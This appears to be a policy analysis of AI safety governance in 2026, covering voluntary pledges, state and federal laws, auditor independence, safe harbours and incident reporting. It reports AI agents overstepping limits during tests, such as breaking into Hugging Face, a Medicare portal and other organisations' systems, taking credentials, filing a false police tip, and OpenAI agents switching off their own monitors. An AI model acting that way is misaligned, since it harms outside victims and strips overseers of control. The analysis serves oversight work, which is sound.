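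A company can withdraw a voluntary safety pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. After the change, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition makes the change understandable, but it also means the pledge would have failed when it was needed most. A legal duty on all the leading developers would make competition much less of an excuse.

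Companies have a mixed record of keeping the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public evidence to score 16 companies against a detailed checklist based on eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

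A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its model weights unprotected, because it might protect them well and publish nothing about it. High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI scored highest, but its monitors were off during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't check many of the companies' promises than that the companies broke them.

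Companies can also keep their safety promises and still do too little, because the promises are weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest scorer could have improved considerably by copying other companies. The study assessed only the written frameworks and did not check what companies did.

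In the $150m example, a promise without a penalty adds nothing to the developer's incentive unless the developer would lose customers, staff or investors by breaking it. Voluntary commitments are useful for trying out new procedures, and companies can adopt them faster than a legislature can pass laws. But they are a poor substitute for duties that cost a company a lot of money and protect strangers.

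### Enforcement under existing laws

Regulators can sometimes act against AI companies under existing general laws. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, and the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't mention SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but didn't follow its own policies. If a court agrees, a voluntary promise will have become enforceable through the law against misleading the public.

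A serious drawback of this approach is that a company can avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Legislators could help further by specifying some of the promises it must contain.

Officials may also get too little information under general laws. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with redacted copies of a few dozen messages and material that was already public. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In Europe, a developer could be fined up to 3% of turnover just for giving incomplete answers to a formal request.

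The penalties are also small. At $2,500 a violation, California would have to prove 20,000 violations a year against one defendant to make up the missing $50m in the example. The order the state is seeking, which would change how OpenAI runs its tests, could therefore improve safety more than the fines would.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally can't fine a company for a first offence. It usually obtains an order first and seeks fines if the company breaks it. A company therefore has a much weaker incentive to comply before its first order than after it.

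### Federal preemption of state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning override them with a federal law on the same subject, but it has not done so for AI safety. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill.

The administration has since tried other methods. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. But neither an executive order nor a policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. California's law was still in force in December 2026.

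The leading bill in Congress has changed several times. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, was narrower and would have barred new state duties on developers in publishing risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making it a "floor", so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

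Technology companies want one national rule. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600bn by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warns that small businesses will struggle most with conflicting rules.

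He has a point about deployers, which may face rules on children, privacy and hiring that differ from state to state. His case is weaker for safety duties on frontier developers. These are large companies, and New York adopted much the same thresholds as California, so one safety framework could meet most of the requirements of both laws.

Supporters of state laws worry that Congress would freeze the rules while the technology changed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem, although courts would have to decide which state laws were stricter than the minimum.

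Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a freeze on state AI laws. But they will have 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto a bill.

A strong federal law could be worth having even if it overrode state laws. In the $150m example, the June draft's fine of $1m a day could have persuaded the developer to buy the precaution, while the fines in California and New York could not have. But the draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Before giving up state laws, a legislator should check that the federal fines are large enough to change a developer's decision and that the duties will last at least as long as the limits on the states.

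## Audit preparation and decide what a good audit earns

A duty to monitor a model or halt it in an emergency does little good unless someone checks that the developer can do so. Few regulators employ enough specialists to do this themselves, so legislators are turning to outside auditors, as does the White House accord. Legislators then have to decide how to keep the auditors honest and what a developer should gain from a favourable report.

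### What an auditor can check

An auditor can find out whether a procedure exists, whether staff follow it and whether it works.

| Question | Monitoring for misuse | Stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure exist? | Read the policy on which accounts staff must review and when they must close them | Read the policy that names who may stop an agent |
| Do staff follow it? | Take a sample of last quarter's alerts and see how staff dealt with each one | Compare the log of alarms with the record of halted runs |
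| Does it work? | Open test accounts, pose as a fraudster and count how many the monitor catches | Set off an alarm without warning on a Saturday night and time how long the agent takes to stop |

Tests and drills reveal the most, because staff can follow a written procedure and still fail to prevent harm. An auditor reading OpenAI's records of the 27 June alarm might have been satisfied, because responders investigated it. A surprise drill would have been more likely to reveal that the staff on call didn't recognise a dangerous run. Tests can also expose technical faults, such as monitors that OpenAI's agents could disable.

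They also take the most work of any kind of check. An auditor can read 60 files in a few days, and if staff ignore 5% of alerts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including one they ignored. Testing the monitor itself takes far more work. A monitor that misses one fraudster in ten would still catch all ten test accounts about 35% of the time, so a perfect score on ten accounts is weak evidence. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 99% of attempts, the auditor would need about 300 attempts without a miss, all designed by somebody who knows how fraudsters work. A drill that stops an agent interrupts real work, and testing a dangerous agent can cause an accident, as it did in July.

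An auditor can reasonably read the documents and sample the records for every procedure, and reserve tests and drills for the procedures whose failure would do the most harm to people outside the organisation.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, a developer with more than $500m in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work as intended.

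The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the payment can't depend on the results, and that neither side may have any other financial interest in the other. These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but auditors know that the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

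Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat were badly inaccurate under a system like this, in which industrial plants had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment covering 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

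For about half of the plants in the experiment, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so legislators can't learn from it which change mattered most. Measuring the smoke from a chimney again is also much easier than repeating an audit of an AI developer. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against letting developers pick their own auditors.

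California has concentrated on supervising auditors instead. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", expert auditors whose status the agency can suspend or end. These auditors may charge a normal market fee to the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on their findings.

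A companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state from 2029 before selling the audits it covers. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. The law also forbids auditors to seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That was better protection against auditors going easy on a future employer. The state agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5m to $10m a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025)).

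For the most dangerous systems, the Gujarat results support having a regulator assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that every developer pays into. In June 2026 Anthropic itself suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The main obstacle is a shortage of auditors. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce have told legislators that the AI auditing profession is "virtually non-existent". If only three firms can do the work, each will expect to audit the same developers again, so random assignment will do less to protect their independence.

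A regulator can spot lenient auditing by looking for developers that change auditors after a critical report, and for auditors who have never written one. Repeating a few audits each year with a different team would reveal more, as it did in Gujarat.

### What the auditor sees and publishes

An auditor who sees only what the developer offers can write an accurate report that misses the main problem.

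Illinois gives auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's report must describe any important breach of the act, the audit methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The public will see much less, because the developer only has to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Legislators could have the auditor write that summary, since a developer will be tempted to play down the worst findings.

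| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All material reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary from the developer; state officials can see the full report |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No right of access in the law | Yearly reports from verification organisations on their methods |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | The developer, from a list of licensed auditors | Unredacted material, staff and records | Results go to a federal office, which publishes overall findings |
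| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | The developer, perhaps with pooled funding | Unredacted risk report, the most capable models, answers to questions | The evaluator publishes its own review |

The schemes also differ in what the auditor has to judge. The Illinois audit checks compliance with an act that largely lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. The federal draft would have had auditors judge every six months whether the framework itself was adequate. That judgement is much more useful, but it requires auditors who know enough to disagree with the developer's own experts.

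An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for long periods instead of visiting once a year. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May and asked why the tests were continuing. An annual auditor might not have learned of it until months after the attack on Hugging Face.

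But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year may start to see its problems as the staff do. The pledges are also voluntary, so their value depends on the terms. A board or large customer should ask whether the evaluators can examine research models that aren't on sale, and whether the company can end their access after a critical report. Anthropic's June proposal is a useful standard for comparison. It would generally let evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

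### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

A safe harbour gives legal protection to a firm that meets a stated standard. In March 2025, California's SB 813 proposed a very strong one, in which private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI models and applications. Under this "certification shield", as the law firm Pillsbury called it, the certificate would be a complete defence if a certified system injured someone or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional.

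The shield would have covered deployers as well as developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but still puts cars using it on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have won damages from either the company or the developer.

In response, the bill's author replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Evidence to the contrary could overturn the presumption (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). This was much weaker protection for developers. A negligence claimant already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption might have changed fairly few verdicts.

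Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, still hoped to offer companies some protection in return for certification. But by January 2026, the official summary of the bill mentioned no protection. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

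Amendments in July 2026 added a much weaker reward, which survived into law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't require the developer to have passed. A victim could presumably point to a bad report, which may discourage developers from commissioning audits they might fail.

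### Whether to offer a safe harbour

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it makes companies more open. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that a company with immunity has less reason to hide its practices, so auditors can find dangers before anyone is hurt. Negligence law can make companies reluctant to write down risks, and a safe harbour would ease that reluctance. Academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 also said that independent specialists can update a standard as the technology changes.

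A strong safe harbour can also persuade a developer to reach the standard. Under strict liability, the $150m precaution saves the hypothetical developer with $20bn only $100m a year. If the precaution also earned a certificate that removed its liability, the developer would avoid the full $200m it expects to lose, so it would buy the precaution.

The problem arises with precautions that the standard doesn't require. Suppose the developer with $100bn already has a certificate for the $150m precaution. Spending another $40m a year on careful work would prevent $100m of expected harm, but the standard doesn't require it. The chance of the $100bn accident is 0.5% a year. If victims had a 20% chance of convincing a court that leaving out the work was careless, the developer would expect to pay $100m a year in damages, so it would do the work. It would stop if the victims' chance fell below 8%.

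| Version of SB 813 | Reward | Victims' chance of winning (invented) | Developer's saving from the $40m of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence | 0% | Nothing: does not do it |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | 5% | $25m: does not do it |
| January 2026 | No legal protection | 20% | $100m: does it |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Audit counts as evidence | 15% | $75m: does it |

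The result for the presumption is the least certain. If the presumption left victims with a 10% chance, the work would save the developer $50m, so the developer would still do it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff made the same point without numbers. They warned of a "check-the-box" approach in which a certified developer has little financial reason to look for new dangers, and a deployer is better off not knowing about them. They also expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom weakened its own case by sponsoring the bill while naming itself as one of the few organisations qualified to issue the certificates.

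The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, pointed out that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. Extra legal protection for complying therefore matters most when the standard is poor, which is when victims most need to be able to sue.

The enacted version keeps the incentive to exceed the standard, but it gives developers less reason to be audited. Suppose an audit costs $5m a year. For the developer with $100bn, the audit pays for itself if it lowers the victims' chance of winning by one percentage point. The developer with $20bn needs a five-point reduction, because it has less to lose.

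California made the right choice for the most powerful systems, because safety standards for them are immature and much of the useful work goes beyond what any standard yet requires. Illinois has also shown that a legislature can make audits compulsory, so it doesn't need to weaken victims' rights in exchange for them. A safe harbour is easier to defend for small deployers whose main risks have well-known remedies, such as narrower permissions for an agent. Even then, it should protect a firm only for procedures the auditor tested, and should end as soon as the firm learns of a danger the audit missed.

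### Contracts, certificates, premiums and tax relief

A good audit can also earn a developer money without taking anything from victims. The developer with $20bn needs another $50m a year to make the $150m precaution worthwhile, and several kinds of reward could provide it.

**Contracts** are the simplest reward. A government or large customer can refuse to buy from developers that lack a good audit, and a contract worth $50m a year in profit would be enough of an incentive. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules.

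Some evidence from other industries suggests that certificates win business. The economists David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian firms that adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, with similar firms that didn't. The adopters' sales grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This is decent evidence that certification brings a commercial reward, but only weak evidence that it makes firms safer. Firms that seek a certificate may also have been better run to begin with.

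Private customers will also mostly ask about harm to themselves. A bank wants to know whether an agent will lose its money, and has less reason to care whether the developer's tests endanger a third party such as Hugging Face. Governments buy on behalf of those third parties too, so their contracts should cover the developer's internal testing as well as the product.

One **certification** can serve many customers. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It dates from 2025 and is too new to show whether certified agents cause less harm. Trout and colleagues prefer the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards. An insurer that pays the claims has good reason to keep a standard strict, much more than a company that earns its money from certificates or commissions. Buyers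 should therefore ask who loses money when a certified agent fails.

**Lower premiums** are the incentive with the best evidence. That evidence comes from insurance for underground fuel tanks, though cyber insurers mostly failed to reward better security. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to set prices using audit reports and test scores, because data on past claims goes out of date quickly. Insurers and brokers would sell these policies.

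The government could offer **tax relief**. A credit worth a third of the $150m precaution would give the developer the $50m it needs. Taxpayers would lose $50m, but society as a whole would still be better off. The credit would also go to richer developers that would have bought the precaution anyway, and it would be worth little to a startup with no taxable profit unless the state paid the credit in cash. Tax credits raise research spending in general, but a credit for safety would also tempt firms to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, so it should depend on passing a test and not on the amount spent.

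A legislator choosing among these should start with government contracts, which need no new tax break and no mature insurance market.

### Box-ticking and outdated standards

Even an honest auditor can give a dangerous developer a clean report if the audit standard covers the wrong things. A checklist question about reasoning monitors would have misled an auditor of OpenAI in June 2026 as easily as it would have misled an insurer.

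A box-ticking audit report is easy to recognise because it lists policies and committees but gives no test results, such as how many test accounts the monitor caught or how long an agent took to stop. If serious incidents keep happening at developers with clean reports, the auditors are probably checking what is easy to check.

Overlapping rules can make this worse by turning audits into paperwork. TechNet warned that schemes in Ohio and Connecticut could leave developers with conflicting "best practices". SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits done under similar rules. That is sensible as long as the other audit included tests at least as demanding.

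Standards also go out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the next annual audit. A draft of SB 813 would have required the state to review its standards at least once a year, but the enacted law requires it to do so only "regularly".

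A fixed schedule is therefore a poor way to decide when a developer needs a new audit. A law could instead require one whenever a developer starts using a markedly more capable model, including internally. Customers and insurers can quickly check whether the audit standard is current by comparing when it was last revised with when the model was built. OpenAI has reported that its agents could switch off their own monitors. If a standard still has no test for this more than a month or two after that report, it is being updated too slowly.

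## Make incidents and near misses known

Developers can face damages, fines or higher insurance premiums only for failures that somebody has discovered. If a company never learns that an AI agent entered its servers, it can't sue, no regulator will investigate, and the developer's insurer won't raise the premium.

Near misses are as valuable to a regulator as events that cause harm. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance may not happen for decades, but a developer may have several near misses to learn from each year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore treats any event that caused harm, or could have, as an incident.

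### Why firms keep quiet

Suppose a developer finds that its agent did $40m of damage to a stranger who hasn't noticed. If the developer discloses the damage, it pays $40m. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that someone will trace the damage to it, so it expects to pay $12m.

If the chance of exposure is 30%, a fine for concealment would have to exceed about $93m to make disclosure cheaper. That fine would bring the total loss on exposure to $133m, and 30% of $133m is $40m, the cost of disclosure. California's maximum fine of $1m for failing to report adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of concealment. Europe's maximum of $600m for a developer with $20bn of turnover would be enough even if the chance of exposure were only 7%.

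Legislators could instead encourage developers to report incidents by reducing the damages they owe, but this would hurt the victim. With a $1m fine for concealment, the developer would report only if it had to pay less than about $12.3m, which would leave the victim almost $28m short. It is fairer to reduce the punishment for a firm that reports promptly and keep the victim's compensation unchanged.

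Employees also hide failures from their own bosses. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* cites a poll of 200 cybersecurity experts in which 48% of security leaders admitted keeping at least one serious incident from their firm's leadership within a year. The poll, by the security company VikingCloud, is too small to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that boards can't assume they hear about every serious incident.

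Concealing an incident can be a crime. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, hid a 2016 data breach while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier one. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received three years' probation. The case should discourage cover-ups, though an IBM security consultant quoted by Austin worries that firms will make scapegoats of their security chiefs.

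### How legal privilege hides the lessons

The fear of lawsuits that makes firms reluctant to write down risks also affects how they investigate incidents. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that if an engineer reports that staff ignored two warnings, the report could help prevent another accident but could also help someone suing the firm.

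Firms protect themselves through legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. American law also protects many documents that a firm prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A hacked firm therefore often asks its lawyers to hire the technical investigators, hoping privilege will cover their findings.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who inside the firm could read the findings, and refused to give insurers or regulators anything in writing. We can't tell from interviews how many later attacks this caused, but a firm could repeat a mistake if its engineers weren't allowed to read about it.

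The lawyers' reason is that sharing an incident report can weaken its legal protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give claimants an outside firm's report on its data breach, partly because the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The bank would also have needed such a report for business purposes anyway. Lawyers still advise companies to assess incidents within a "privileged internal investigation", as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* does.

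Legal privilege could do more harm in AI because developers hold so much of the evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an AI system may behave differently when investigators run it again. Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce an incident without the original logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep.

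Legislators could require developers to preserve the logs, model version and test environment, and to give the regulator a factual account regardless of who hired the investigators. Lawyers' advice about liability could stay private. If a developer has paid for a long investigation but can't produce any engineering recommendations from it, the regulator should suspect that legal privilege is hindering efforts to learn from the incident.

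### How long victims waited in 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal test, to research medical spending. The agent read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it saw patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

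OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the incident and notifying the agency to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have warned the agency that something was probably wrong and sent the details later, since a developer needs time to check what its agent did.

Anthropic notified victims faster once it had found the break-ins, though the earliest dated from April. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, identified three break-ins the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agents took credentials from one victim and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

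| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October |

In both Anthropic cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. The false tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article, written by an executive at a security company, adds that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

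This is a problem for reporting laws, because their deadlines usually start at discovery, which gives a firm a reason to investigate slowly unless it also has a duty to look for incidents. If OpenAI had been required to notify the Australians within 72 hours of 12 August, the Australians would have heard 26 days sooner. If it had also been required to review the logs of any agent with internet access within a week, they could have heard 73 days sooner.

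Members of Congress have asked Anthropic whether anybody noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for reading the logs. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office said the company's first response didn't answer these questions. Regulators should ask every developer the same questions, because a firm may have evidence of a break-in for months before it officially discovers the break-in.

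The recipient also has to be ready. Australian staff checked the mailbox only once a day, and an earlier audit found that the same agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Governments should give developers an emergency contact who answers at weekends.

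### What developers have to report

The three main laws differ in what they count as an incident and how quickly a developer has to report it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | The same definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
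| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | The new oversight office | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
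| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report from the office | No routine publication |

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must also report incidents separately, within 2 to 15 days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that, under this year's amendments, some of these providers now notify the AI Office directly instead of member states.

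Most of California's definition requires somebody to have been hurt. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that New York has copied the definition. The Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1bn of damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in this way.

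None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. Ordinary data breach laws don't either, because they generally apply to whoever holds the personal data. If the agent had copied patient records, the agency would have been responsible under Australian law for notifying the patients, but it might not have known about the copying. A legislator could fix this with one sentence requiring a developer to warn any outsider whose systems its agent has entered.

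California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also excludes some misuse, such as a user's plan to shoot ten people, even if the developer's staff have read the plan. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns an alleged failure to report misuse of this kind.

A federal bill would cover more near misses. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report within seven days if a covered model tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Firms could file an early report and add to it later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This is sensible because first accounts are often wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, but its later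 assessment identified recklessness and biased reasoning in the models themselves.

### The White House warning of October 2026

In October, Anthropic disclosed that an agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had just created, responded that AI companies had a national security duty to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article adds that the report of the statement mentioned no sanctions and no way to check compliance.

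The warning doesn't appear to have a legal basis of its own. A White House task force can't create a general duty for private companies by issuing a statement. That takes a statute, or an agency that a statute authorises to make rules. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027. Until then, a developer that doesn't report breaks no new law, though companies may comply because they want government contracts and goodwill.

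Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Developers can report both to the agencies.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. Separating harmful autonomous behaviour from misuse in this way is useful for research, but a developer may not know the cause for weeks, so it should report the incident before classifying it.

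### How NASA's reporting system protects pilots

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew who died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

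1. A pilot, controller or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts may telephone to clarify the details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter and return the slip with the person's name on it.
3. NASA issues safety alerts and puts the anonymous account in a public database.
4. The FAA can't use the report to punish the reporter, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

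If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter wrote to NASA within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and the reporter had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

People have sent NASA more than two million reports, so the protection evidently encourages reporting. The total doesn't measure how many crashes the system has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean only that people have become more willing to report.

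NASA's reporting system for pilots would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few developers run the most powerful agents, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Pilots also usually share the danger with their passengers, whereas an AI developer can be safe while other people are harmed. NASA's system mainly protects individual workers, so its example is weak support for giving a whole company immunity.

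### Compulsory or voluntary, public or confidential

Voluntary reporting works best for near misses, because officials usually can't prove that a firm failed to report one. Compulsory reporting is better for serious harm, when a firm has the most to gain from staying silent. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's.

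A compulsory system can still protect people who report. European aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. They require officials to remove names from reports, and they protect staff from punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

Some proposals would protect the company as well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit from regulators, for firms that disclose near misses. Credit is better when outsiders are harmed, because they should still get compensation. America's 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies is a useful compromise. Claimants can't use a company's report to the government as evidence, but they can still seek the underlying logs. The rules needed to bring the law's reporting duties into force are still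 unfinished.

Public reports help other firms find their own failures. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Without that disclosure, the victims of Anthropic's failures might have waited much longer to find out. The leading developers also have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Sharing information privately also doesn't help victims who are outside the agreement.

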